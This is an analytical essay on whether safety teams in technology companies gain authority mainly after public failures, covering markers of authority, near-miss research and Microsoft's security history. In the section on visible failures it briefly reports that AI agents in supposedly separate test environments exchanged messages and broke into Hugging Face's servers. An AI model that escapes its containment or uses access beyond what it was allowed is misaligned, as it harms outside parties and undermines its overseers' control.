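# Do safety teams in technology companies gain authority mainly after visible failures?

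## What authority means for a safety team, and how to test the claim

Large technology companies employ teams whose main job is to prevent harm from the companies' products and systems. Some of these teams keep intruders out of networks, some deal with people who abuse an online service, and some test AI models for dangerous behaviour. "Safety function" here means any such team. Their power varies a great deal. Some can delay a product for months, while others write warnings that nobody has to answer.

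One explanation for the difference is that safety functions gain real power mainly after something goes wrong in public. If so, this matters a lot for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn that way. The claim is too vague to test without defining "power", "failure" and "mainly", and "mainly" is the hardest of the three to define.

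### Three kinds of safety function

Security teams protect a company's systems and data from people trying to break in. Alex Stamos, who ran security at Yahoo and Facebook, wrote the textbook *Fighting the Forever War* with Grossman and Pfefferkorn. It ranks passwords and account management as by far the largest source of security harm, followed by unpatched software and configuration mistakes. Attacks through previously unknown flaws make up a tiny fraction. So security staff spend their days managing logins, installing fixes, looking for badly configured servers and responding to break-ins. They usually report to the chief information security officer, or CISO.

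Trust and safety teams deal with abuse, which Stamos and his co-authors define as the technically correct use of a product to cause harm. Sending a threat through a messaging service is abuse because the service works as designed, whereas tricking a database into giving up private messages is a security problem. The staff write rules about what users may post, supervise the reviewers who work through user reports, build software to detect abuse, investigate networks of suspicious accounts and answer requests from the police. Companies have had such teams since the late 1990s. The professional association for trust and safety put the number of people working in the field at over 100,000 worldwide in 2025, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025).

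AI safety teams work on how AI models behave. OpenAI's head of safety systems oversaw work on getting models to behave as intended, on the rules for rewarding them in training, and on tests for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Many companies also have red teams, which attack a model to find out what it will do wrong.

These jobs are not clearly separated. Interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) showed that trust and safety staff and AI ethics staff often have overlapping mandates and do similar work. When an AI model breaks into another company's servers, as several did in 2026, the incident is a problem for both the security team and the AI safety team.

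### Five markers of authority

Authority here means the power to change what a company does. A safety team can have this power over some decisions and not others, as in an invented case that Stamos and his co-authors use for teaching. A social media company plans a short-video feature. The product manager registers the project, which triggers a safety review, and the reviewers foresee that criminals could use the videos to advertise the sexual exploitation of children. The review leads the company to write new enforcement guidelines, train thousands of content reviewers and start work on detection software. The feature still launches before the safety staff feel ready, because the chief executive has timed it for a quarterly call with investors and they can't move the date.

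Five markers make it possible to say what a team like that has and what it lacks.

A safety team's reporting line is the chain of managers between it and the chief executive or board. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* says that reporting directly to the chief executive signals that the team's work is a priority. Under the chief operating officer, the team's needs may lose out when they conflict with revenue, and under the chief legal officer, it may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products. Some companies instead spread safety staff across business units. This puts them closer to design decisions, but they then report to managers whose growth targets they might have to obstruct.

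Resources are staff, budget and, for AI teams, computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never got close to that amount and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%.

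Another marker of authority is the right to stop or delay a product. A company can build this right into a release gate, a check that a product must pass before it ships, or give it to a person or committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that a safety committee of its board would have authority to delay a release until its concerns were addressed. This marker is common on paper. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and ten of the twelve got at least half marks for saying how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But many of the same policies left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Evidence that someone has used the right is stronger. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the chair of OpenAI's committee that the committee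 had formally requested a delay twice.

A safety team needs access to information to see a problem, and protection for dissent to be able to report it. In 2017 Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, had the information and a route to the board, but not much protection. That September he told the board's audit committee that his team had probably not found all of the Russian propaganda on the site. By his account, this was the first the board had heard of an investigation that was already six months old. The next morning Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, told him in front of more than twenty colleagues that he had betrayed her and Mark Zuckerberg.

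This marker is also the hardest to judge from outside. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the company said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, while one of the researchers said it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI gave few further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

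The last marker is persistence, meaning whether the team keeps the other four after attention fades. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Further cuts came in 2024 and 2025, even as European and British law gave platforms more safety duties, according to Stamos (2026) in *How do Tech Companies Work*. It can be hard to tell whether a team still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

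Teams often improve on one marker of authority while staying the same or declining on another, as in corporate security. TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles* gives the main results of a 2026 report by the advisory firm IANS, which surveyed more than 600 security leaders. Some 47% of large enterprises had raised security to executive rank, up from 33% in 2023. But 64% of CISOs still reported to an IT boss, and 52% considered their responsibilities unmanageable with the resources they had.

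OpenAI's board committee has a similar imbalance. It has used its power to delay releases, but its members are part-time, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that it had any dedicated staff. The committee can stop a model it has doubts about, but it may have to rely on the company's own employees to raise those doubts.

A headline about a company "strengthening" its safety team usually covers only one of the five markers, so the other four need checking separately. The markers are fairly close to what regulators have begun to ask for. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to giving the people who manage the most serious AI risks enough staff, money, information and computing power.

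### What counts as a visible failure

A visible failure is a harm or breach that people outside the company know about. Outsiders can learn of it well after the trouble began. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not grasp the significance. In July agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The failure became visible that month, when first Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it. Anything OpenAI changed in June would count as a change before a visible failure, even though there were already warning signs inside the company.

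Those early messages look like a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss can prompt a company to act, or it can reassure people that the safeguards work. Near misses should be counted separately from visible failures, because companies would rarely act on them if the claim were true.

A whistleblower's disclosure is harder to classify. If it reveals a harm, it makes a hidden failure visible, but it may only reveal a practice. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. Bad publicity about a contract, with no breach or injury involved, led to more protection for dissent, at least on paper.

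New laws can have the same effect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new safety framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Laws may often be responses to somebody's failure, which would make failure an indirect cause, but that is a claim about legislatures and needs its own evidence.

A rival's failure raises the same difficulty. Suppose one company has an accident and its competitor promptly gives its own safety team a veto. This is early empowerment for the competitor, which hasn't had a failure of its own, but late for the industry. Such cases are best recorded separately rather than added to whichever total they would help.

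### Two readings of "mainly after failures"

In an invented example, researchers observe 100 firms over a fixed period. Twenty suffer a visible failure, and 12 of those 20 then empower their safety team. The other 80 suffer no failure, and 16 of them empower their safety team.

| Invented example | Empowered the team | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No visible failure | 16 | 64 | 80 |
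| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

In this example, a firm is three times as likely to empower its safety team after a failure (60%) as without one (20%). But 16 of the 28 teams that gained authority (57%) did so without a failure. The claim that authority comes mainly after failures is therefore true if it means that firms are much more likely to act after a failure, and false if it means that most empowerments follow one.

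The two readings come apart because failures are uncommon in the example. A low rate among 80 firms can produce more cases than a high rate among 20. In general, let *f* be the fraction of firms that suffer a failure, *p* the rate of empowerment among them, and *q* the rate among the rest. Most empowerments follow a failure only if

*p* / *q* > (1 − *f*) / *f*

With *f* at 0.2, the right-hand side is 4, so a rate three times as high is not enough. If 40 of the 100 firms had suffered a failure and the two rates stayed the same, there would be 24 empowerments after failures and 12 without, so two-thirds would follow a failure. That share would be higher only because more firms happened to fail.

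Over a long enough period, nearly every large technology company has some visible failure, so nearly everything it does comes "after a failure" in a trivial sense. The share reading is therefore meaningful only if the failure is of the kind the team guards against and the change follows within a reasonably short time. For example, a privacy scandal in 2018 does little to explain why a company hired AI safety researchers in 2023.

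Which reading matters depends on the question. Someone predicting what a company will do after a bad incident needs the rate. Someone asking whether safety teams ever get power without a disaster needs the 16, along with the 64 firms that had no failure and did nothing. The 20% in the table matters most for risks where the first failure could leave no chance to respond.

### Why famous cases mislead

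Now suppose that a writer studies the same 100 firms by collecting well-known incidents and asking what each company did next. This is a natural method because incidents leave news stories, court records and official inquiries. It will find most of the 12 firms that failed and then reformed but miss most of the 16, because a company that gives its security chief a veto without an incident leaves little public record.

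Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collection includes 11 of the 12 empowerments that followed a failure and only 2 of the 16 that didn't. Then 11 of 13 empowerments, or 85%, appear to follow a failure, when the true figure is 12 of 28, or 43%. The collection also has almost nothing on the 64 firms where nothing happened and nothing changed, so it can't be used to calculate the 20% rate of empowerment among firms without a failure, which any comparison needs. It may also miss some of the eight firms that failed and did nothing, because a company that carries on unchanged after a breach doesn't make much of a story either.

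Counting press releases would overstate how often companies empower safety teams early, just as counting scandals understates it. Companies like to announce new safety teams, and an announcement made before any failure looks like early empowerment. Superalignment would have counted as a clear case in July 2023, but by the following May it no longer existed and, according to Kahn's sources, it had never received the promised computing power.

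### What would count for and against the claim

The first thing to check is the order of events, because people tend to remember a reform as the consequence of the nearest scandal. On 11 July 2026 Stan reported that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a newly created vice president of research and safety. Ten days later the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Someone looking back a year later could easily list the reorganisation as a response to the break-in, but it happened before the break-in was public. It is also doubtful that the change gave the safety teams more authority, since Stan notes that it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had folded safety into a structure under a research lead.

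Even when a change follows a failure, the company may have been planning it already. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, because of the Hugging Face incident and signs that a coming model might have critical hacking ability. But OpenAI had already committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and had last updated it in April 2025. The framework was also due for revision before any model reached a critical level of ability. The incident may have sped up the update or made it stricter, but it wasn't the only reason for it. A change that the company had rejected or never considered before the failure would support the claim, while a budget or draft policy that predates the failure and already contains the change would count against it.

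Testing the claim requires comparing breached firms with similar firms that were not breached, because safety teams may be gaining authority across the industry for other reasons. Imagine a large company that suffered a breach in 2024 and had promoted its CISO to executive rank by 2026. The promotion might have happened without the breach, since the IANS survey found that the share of large enterprises with security at executive rank rose by 14 percentage points over roughly the same period. TechTarget's summary does not separate breached firms from the rest, so it can't show whether breaches drove the rise. If the claim is right, safety teams gained more authority at breached firms than at similar firms that were not breached. The firms must be similar because big companies with many users attract more attackers, and also more regulators and journalists, who might have pushed them to build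 up their safety teams anyway. If teams at the other firms gained just as much authority, the breach probably made little difference.

Finally, the change has to last. A company in the middle of a scandal has good reason to appoint someone senior and publicize it, so the test is what that person can still do two or three years later, after a round of layoffs or a change of chief executive. If teams empowered after a failure keep their staff and their right to delay a product, while teams empowered in quiet times lose theirs, the claim is stronger than the simple counts suggest. If both kinds of team lose authority at the same rate, a visible failure brings a safety team a period of attention, and something else must explain why some teams keep their power.

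## Why companies may wait for a failure before acting

Giving a safety team more staff or a veto immediately costs a company money and delays its products. The benefit, perhaps years later, is a harm that doesn't happen, so nobody can point to it. Researchers have studied how managers handle this kind of choice in car plants, chemical works, airlines and space programmes, but much less in technology companies, so most of their findings apply to technology safety teams only by analogy.

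### How pressure for output squeezes out prevention

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, they had carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies so often abandon improvement programmes that work well elsewhere.

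In Repenning and Sterman's explanation, a team's output depends on the hours people work and the capability of the process, meaning how much usable work each hour produces. Maintenance, training and tracing defects to their causes build capability slowly, and it declines without them. When output falls short of the target, a manager can ask for more work or give people time to improve the process. Asking for more work has a quicker effect, but people soon run out of spare hours and make time by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises again because capability takes a while to decline. When it does, the shortfall returns larger, the manager presses harder, and even less time goes to prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same loop can also build capability, since a process that works well leaves people time to improve it further, but in most of the companies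 they studied it reduced capability.

Managers in the trap get misleading feedback. Suppose a manager presses for the equivalent of six more productive hours per person each week. Staff find two by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the extra output, credits all of it to harder work, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. The breakdowns come much later, when few people will connect them with the work that was dropped. Meanwhile the company promotes people who rescue troubled projects, so a safety team eventually has to ask for its budget from executives who made their careers in emergencies.

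A company can put off much of its security work, such as installing fixes or removing old accounts, for months with no visible effect. In *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, Jalali, Siegel and Madnick built a simulation game in which players invested in defences that took time to build, while attacks came unpredictably. Over 1,479 runs, experienced security professionals made much the same mistakes as an inexperienced group and understood the delays no better. A game leaves out a lot, but the result suggests that hiring more experienced managers won't solve the problem.

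The capability trap explains why companies neglect prevention before a failure, but it doesn't imply that a failure fixes the problem. In chemical plants, each breakdown took mechanics away from planned maintenance, which led to more breakdowns. Similarly, a security team that spends six months cleaning up after a breach could have less time for prevention, making further breaches more likely. For the team to end up stronger, senior managers have to decide that the process was at fault and pay for extra staff, but Repenning and Sterman found that managers were more inclined to blame the workers.

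Companies can also start investing in prevention without a disaster, as Du Pont and BP did. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont learned from a comparison with competitors that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry leaders, while its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. A team there devised a role-playing game that let staff experience years of neglected maintenance in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that hadn't, they rose by an average of 7%. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer started a similar programme. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. One team there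 spent $5,000 and two weeks to stop the refinery burning off butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years, and this saved $1.5 million a year.

The Du Pont plants that joined may have been better run in the first place, so the programme may account for less of the gap than it appears to. Both companies regularly paid for broken pumps and could see those bills fall. A team guarding against a once-in-a-century event has no regular bills like these to show that its work is helping. Even at Du Pont, company-wide cost cuts later weakened the programme.

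### How a lucky escape passes for a success

People may judge a near miss as a success, which weakens what should be a safety team's best argument before a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, along with NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, and only the manager of the failed mission got significantly different ratings. This suggests that a manager who takes a bad risk and gets lucky is unlikely to be criticized for it.

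In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices afterwards than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near miss made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. So they had not necessarily concluded that the system was sturdier than they had thought, which could have justified the extra risk. The wider tendency to judge decisions by their results is well supported, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* records a successful 2023 replication of a classic 1988 experiment on it.

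How people describe a near miss can determine whether they become more or less cautious. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who thought of the near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Access to information is therefore more valuable to a safety team than it may look, because whoever writes the incident report chooses between these two descriptions.

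Airlines learn from near misses, within limits. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, they found that carriers learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. In effect, an accident still had to come first, though it could be an old one. Carriers did not question other habits. For example, pilots had landed safely at Burbank, California, using a steep, fast approach to a short runway, until a Southwest Airlines jet went through the metal fence at the end in March 2000 and stopped near a petrol station.

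Near misses are hard to interpret even when they are counted. During one month at four American airports, no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but Atlanta recorded 21 occasions when two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision, and Memphis recorded five. Memphis had far less traffic, so its rate was higher, at about 30 per 100,000 aircraft interactions compared with about 8 at Atlanta. A higher rate could mean that an airport is more dangerous or that its controllers are better at keeping aircraft safely close together.

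The same question is harder in computer security, where it isn't clear which events to count. In *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real treat a near miss as a potentially successful attack that someone or something stopped just in time, and they propose four categories because the field had no agreed definition. A large company's defences block attacks all day. If the security team reports every one as a near miss, executives will reasonably stop reading the reports, and if it reports none, they will think nobody is attacking the company.

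Tinsley has since written that many, and perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This claim covers only the near misses that came before disasters, so it doesn't show how many near misses are not followed by a disaster.

### What organisations learn from failing

In 2002, foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket. The mission went ahead safely, and NASA investigated very little. A few months later, foam broke off the shuttle Columbia, which was destroyed with its crew of seven. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and a commission held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

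In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) looked for the same pattern in orbital launches. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. For each launch, they estimated how the number of earlier successes and failures at the organisation affected the chance of failure. Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again, whereas past successes seemed to make little difference. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

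Launches suit this kind of study because a rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, and a failure is hard to hide. But Madsen and Desai use "learning" to mean failing less often, and they did not measure who had authority inside these organisations. Engineers can redesign a faulty valve so that the next rocket flies better without the safety staff gaining any say over when it flies.

Counting failures to date, a common method in this field, can also produce apparent evidence of learning where none occurred. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed this in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* by applying the method to randomly generated data. They list the launch study among those that use this approach. An awards committee that honoured their paper in 2026 called the flaw fundamental (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

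An invented example shows one way that chance can make organisations appear to learn from failure. Four organisations each launch two rockets, and a coin toss decides whether each launch succeeds. One organisation fails twice, one succeeds twice, one fails and then succeeds, and one succeeds and then fails. Because some organisations are better than others, a researcher may compare each one only with its own record. The two with identical results then drop out of the comparison. In the other two, the only launch that followed a failure succeeded, while two of the other three launches failed.

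This makes the estimates, including the 89% and 34%, weaker evidence than they look, though it doesn't prove that rocket makers learned nothing from their failures. Bennett and Snyder also point out that qualitative studies of management tend to find that learning from failure is the exception. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the statistical evidence for such learning comes mostly from settings where failures are rare and have clear causes. That description fits a breach through an unpatched server well enough, but not an AI model that behaves badly for reasons its makers can't explain.

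People also tend to believe that others learn from failure. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* describes a study in which participants guessed that 58% of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on their second attempt, when the true figure was 35%. The same optimism probably makes people more likely to believe stories of companies reformed by disaster.

### How much reaction is reasonable

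Some reaction to failure is reasonable, because a disaster is evidence that disasters are more likely than people thought. How much they should raise their estimate depends on what they knew before.

Suppose a manager thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1% but isn't sure. A standard way to represent this belief is a Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown probability using two numbers, *a* and *b*. The best estimate of the probability is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each year with a disaster adds one to *a*, and each year without one adds one to *b*. A manager who starts at Beta(1, 99) has an estimate of 1/100, or 1%.

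Five years without a disaster lower the estimate to 1/105, or 0.95%. A disaster in the sixth year would raise it to 2/106, or 1.89%. If a disaster would cost $200 million, the expected yearly loss falls from $2.0 million to $1.9 million over the five quiet years, then doubles to $3.8 million after the disaster. The manager has weighed every year's evidence correctly, but someone who sees only the budget requests might conclude that only a disaster gets the manager's attention.

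The size of the jump depends on how confident the manager was. The table shows this for three degrees of confidence, with the same starting estimate of 1% and the same six years.

| Starting belief | Expected yearly loss at the start | After five clean years | After a disaster in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9), very unsure | $2.0 million | $1.3 million | $13.8 million |
| Beta(1, 99) | $2.0 million | $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
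| Beta(10, 990), fairly sure | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |

A single accident gives a company good reason to change its plans a lot if the kind of risk is new, but should barely change them if the company has long experience of that risk. AI companies are closer to the first case, so a strong reaction to their first serious incident wouldn't by itself show that they had been careless beforehand.

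Suppose a stricter release gate would halve the yearly chance of disaster for the manager in the middle row. The gate would be worth about $0.95 million a year to the company after the five clean years, and about $1.9 million a year after the disaster. If it costs $1.5 million a year, the company is right to refuse it before the disaster and adopt it afterwards. If it costs $0.5 million, the company should have adopted it before the disaster. If it costs $3 million, adopting it is an overreaction even after the disaster.

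Outsiders rarely know these numbers, but some behaviour suggests that a company reacts too little. One sign is leaving a cheap fix undone for years when the company's own staff know how to make it, as with the butane at Lima. Another is ignoring a near miss and then reforming after an intrusion through the same weakness. If an intruder reaches the customer database and leaves empty-handed only because the server happens to crash, the company learns almost as much about its defences as it would from a theft. After a theft, it also learns what the lawsuits and lost customers cost, so a somewhat larger reaction is fair.

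*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) uses close football matches to test for overreaction. Coaches cut players' ratings sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled, even though luck plays a large part in close matches and narrow losers should get about the same ratings as narrow winners. The equivalent test for companies would compare firms that attackers narrowly breached with firms that narrowly escaped the same attack. Researchers have attempted rougher versions in statistical studies of breached firms and of banks. A difference in how the two groups responded would show that luck was affecting decisions. Deciding whether the unlucky firms did too much or the lucky ones too little would still require a comparison of costs and benefits like the one for the release gate.

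In the Beta example, the manager would need 94 more years without a disaster before the estimate fell back to 1%. So a company that strengthens its safety team after a breach can't justify cutting it three years later just because there were no further incidents. It would need to argue that the team had fixed the underlying weakness and that the fix would last without the people who made it.

All of this counts only the company's own loss. If the same disaster also cost other people $800 million, the $3 million gate would have been well worth its cost to society in every year, but refusing it would still have served the company's interests. Laws and lawsuits, unlike better reasoning by managers, can close this gap between the company's interests and society's by making the company pay for more of the harm.

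### Organisations that treat small failures as routine

Some researchers think organisations don't have to wait for a disaster before acting. *The Opposite of Complacent* (Luce, 2019) traces their work to the University of California, Berkeley, about three decades earlier. Karlene Roberts and others there studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work all day but have surprisingly few serious accidents.

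In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described what such organisations have in common. Staff treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong, and they distrust simple explanations. Leaders keep in close touch with front-line work. Crews practise recovering from trouble, and in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. In a story often told in this literature, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck. Stamos got a very different response when he told Facebook's board about a problem his team had not finished measuring.

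These habits cost money because an organisation needs spare people and time for training, and its leaders have to accept lost output whenever someone raises a false alarm. People also have to be able to report their own mistakes without being punished, or small failures will stay hidden. The capability trap gradually weakens these conditions, which may be why high reliability seems to be rare in ordinary businesses. The approach also depends on having small failures to notice, and some of the worst AI risks may not produce them.

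The main criticism is that researchers picked these organisations because they had good records, then credited the records to whatever habits they found. Organisations that had the same habits but suffered a disaster would not have been in the sample. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An organisation with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, but even at a 5% yearly chance, it would still have about a 60% chance.

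The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will happen, however good the management is, in systems that are complicated enough and move too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow's supporters read Scott Sagan's history of close calls with American nuclear weapons as a series of lucky escapes, while his opponents read it as evidence that the safeguards held every time. A fair test would start with organisations with and without these safety habits, then follow both groups to see which had more accidents.

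The criticism weakens the claim that these habits prevent accidents more than the claim that an organisation can give people this kind of authority. Even if the missing tool would never have harmed anyone, a junior sailor stopped flight operations and the navy thanked him for it. But naval aviators had been dying in deck accidents for decades before the Berkeley researchers came aboard, and many of the rules the researchers admired were written after those deaths, so the navy isn't a clear example of an organisation giving people authority before failures occur.

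## Microsoft's security organisation, 2002 to 2026

Microsoft's security staff twice gained authority after public failures, in 2002 and 2024, and lost much of it in between. The history is unusually well documented because several people who worked there before the first change have written about it, and a US government board investigated a failure that led to the second. Comparing the same company before and after each failure also avoids some of the uncertainty of comparing different firms.

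### The worms of 2001

In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without anyone's help), Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. In April that year, Christopher Budd had joined the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reported flaws in the company's products. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo*, he recalls that the worms pushed the team to breaking point, and that the company gave security far too little staff and priority for the threats it faced.

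The response team belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server. Budd takes this as a sign of how little security mattered. But he also says that the server marketing staff saw the value of fixing flaws when nobody else did, and that they let the team handle flaws in every Microsoft product. Other product groups often resisted, and the team kept a list of their usual excuses. One was that nobody would find a flaw because nobody had found one so far.

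Windows XP went on sale that autumn. Within weeks the security firm eEye reported a flaw in it that a worm could have used, and Microsoft issued a fix just before Christmas. Budd and his colleagues expected many more such flaws.

Some security work was already growing elsewhere in the company. In recollections that Microsoft published in 2022, the security engineer Michael Howard described a small team called the Secure Windows Initiative, which worked with individual development groups to make their features safer. This went well, but the team couldn't reach enough of them, so Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, to answer the questions they kept hearing. Lessons from the worms later went into the book.

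In October 2001 the security staff for .NET, a software platform that Microsoft was about to release, showed Howard some flaws they had found. The flaws worried the company enough that it paused development, trained everyone on the project and searched for more. Nobody had attacked .NET, so the pause came before any failure of that product. But it came only weeks after Nimda, when Howard could already feel the company changing.

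### What changed after the memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, they had to choose security. Bekker's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* cites a *New York Times* report that Microsoft would stop developing new operating system software throughout February and send 7,000 programmers for security training. If all 7,000 spent the full month on it, that amounted to nearly 600 years of programmers' work.

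Cherry (2002) reported in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that the Windows Division had stopped writing new code for Windows .NET Server, its next product. Staff took a course based on Howard and LeBlanc's book. Program managers then reviewed their specifications, developers their code, and testers their test plans. Microsoft also hired Scott Charney, a former Justice Department lawyer, as chief security strategist, and made Mike Nash vice president of a security business unit inside the Windows Division.

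Budd, who had not known about the memo beforehand, says it removed the resistance that had made the response team's work so hard. Staff could now quote Gates to colleagues whose main concern was revenue.

The Security Development Lifecycle gave security staff lasting authority, which a one-month halt could not. It set security requirements for each stage of building a product, and Microsoft made it compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Designers had to list the ways an attacker might abuse a feature before anyone built it. A "bug bar" defined which flaws were serious enough that the team had to fix them. In a final security review, an adviser from outside the product team checked the work against the requirements. If the adviser and the team could not agree on an exception, the product could not ship unless senior executives allowed it.

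The final review was a stronger release gate than many companies have today. To ship, a product team needed the adviser's approval or an executive willing to overrule the adviser, so it could no longer ignore a security objection. Mark Cartwright, who later managed the programme, said some groups complained that the requirements suited Windows better than their own products. Microsoft adapted the requirements instead of letting those groups opt out.

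None of this stopped the attacks at first. According to Budd, the Slammer and Blaster worms of the next two years did more damage than Code Red and Nimda. These attacks may have helped the security staff keep their new authority by reminding executives why they had granted it.

### Why the third initiative took hold

In January 2002, Cherry pointed out in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* that Gates's memo had started Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry thought it was more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the company's top executive and was the first to cover every product group.

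Howard's experience fits this explanation. The Secure Windows Initiative, probably one of the two earlier efforts, had expertise and willing partners, but it could only help one group at a time. After the memo, groups had to accept help even if they didn't want it.

The worms also gave Gates a commercial reason to act. Howard recalls that they had led some customers to reconsider using Microsoft's web server software. In the memo, Gates argued that people would not be willing or able to use the rest of the company's work unless .NET was trustworthy. Microsoft put the .NET tools on its website for developers the same day. By January 2002, a security team asking for more staff could point to customers who were already considering leaving, whereas in 2000 it would have had to argue that they might.

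But Microsoft had prepared much of what it did in February 2002 before the memo. The trainers had a textbook, and the .NET team had already tried out a halt in development. Craig Mundie, a senior executive who reported to Gates, had been working on a company-wide plan since at least the autumn. In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him the book, which Gates read over the weekend. If the worms had hit a company without this preparation, the same memo might have caused a month of confusion and changed little.

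Most likely, the worms made the change much larger and faster, but people inside the company had already worked out what it should be. Without the worms, Microsoft would probably have kept a small security team in 2002, but it is much less likely that it would have stopped work on its most important product for a month.

### How security lost ground, 2014 to 2023

In January 2012, Budd wrote that Microsoft's security response had become "rather boring from the outside". In September 2014, during a round of 18,000 job cuts, the company broke up the Trustworthy Computing group. It cut an unspecified number of the group's jobs and moved the security staff to the Cloud and Enterprise division and the privacy staff to the legal department, according to *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014).

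Charney, who had led the group, answered the critics in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014). He wrote that he had designed the changes himself, because the old methods suited boxed software released every three years and cloud services changed far more often. He said his team would keep company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle. Budd, by then at the security firm Trend Micro, also defended the move. He argued that security staff inside a product group could influence a design from the start, and that most of the improvements had come before Microsoft set up a separate group in 2008. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft kills off its Trustworthy Computing Group* (2014), one critic of how Microsoft handled the break-up said the initiative had probably never been much more than marketing and lobbying.

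The halt in Windows development makes that last view hard to accept, but Charney was right about the software. A final review gives a security team a lot of power when a product ships once every three years, because the team can delay the release, but a service that changes every day has no final version to delay. The team needed a new way to block insecure changes, and had to find one while reporting to the division that was trying to expand the cloud business.

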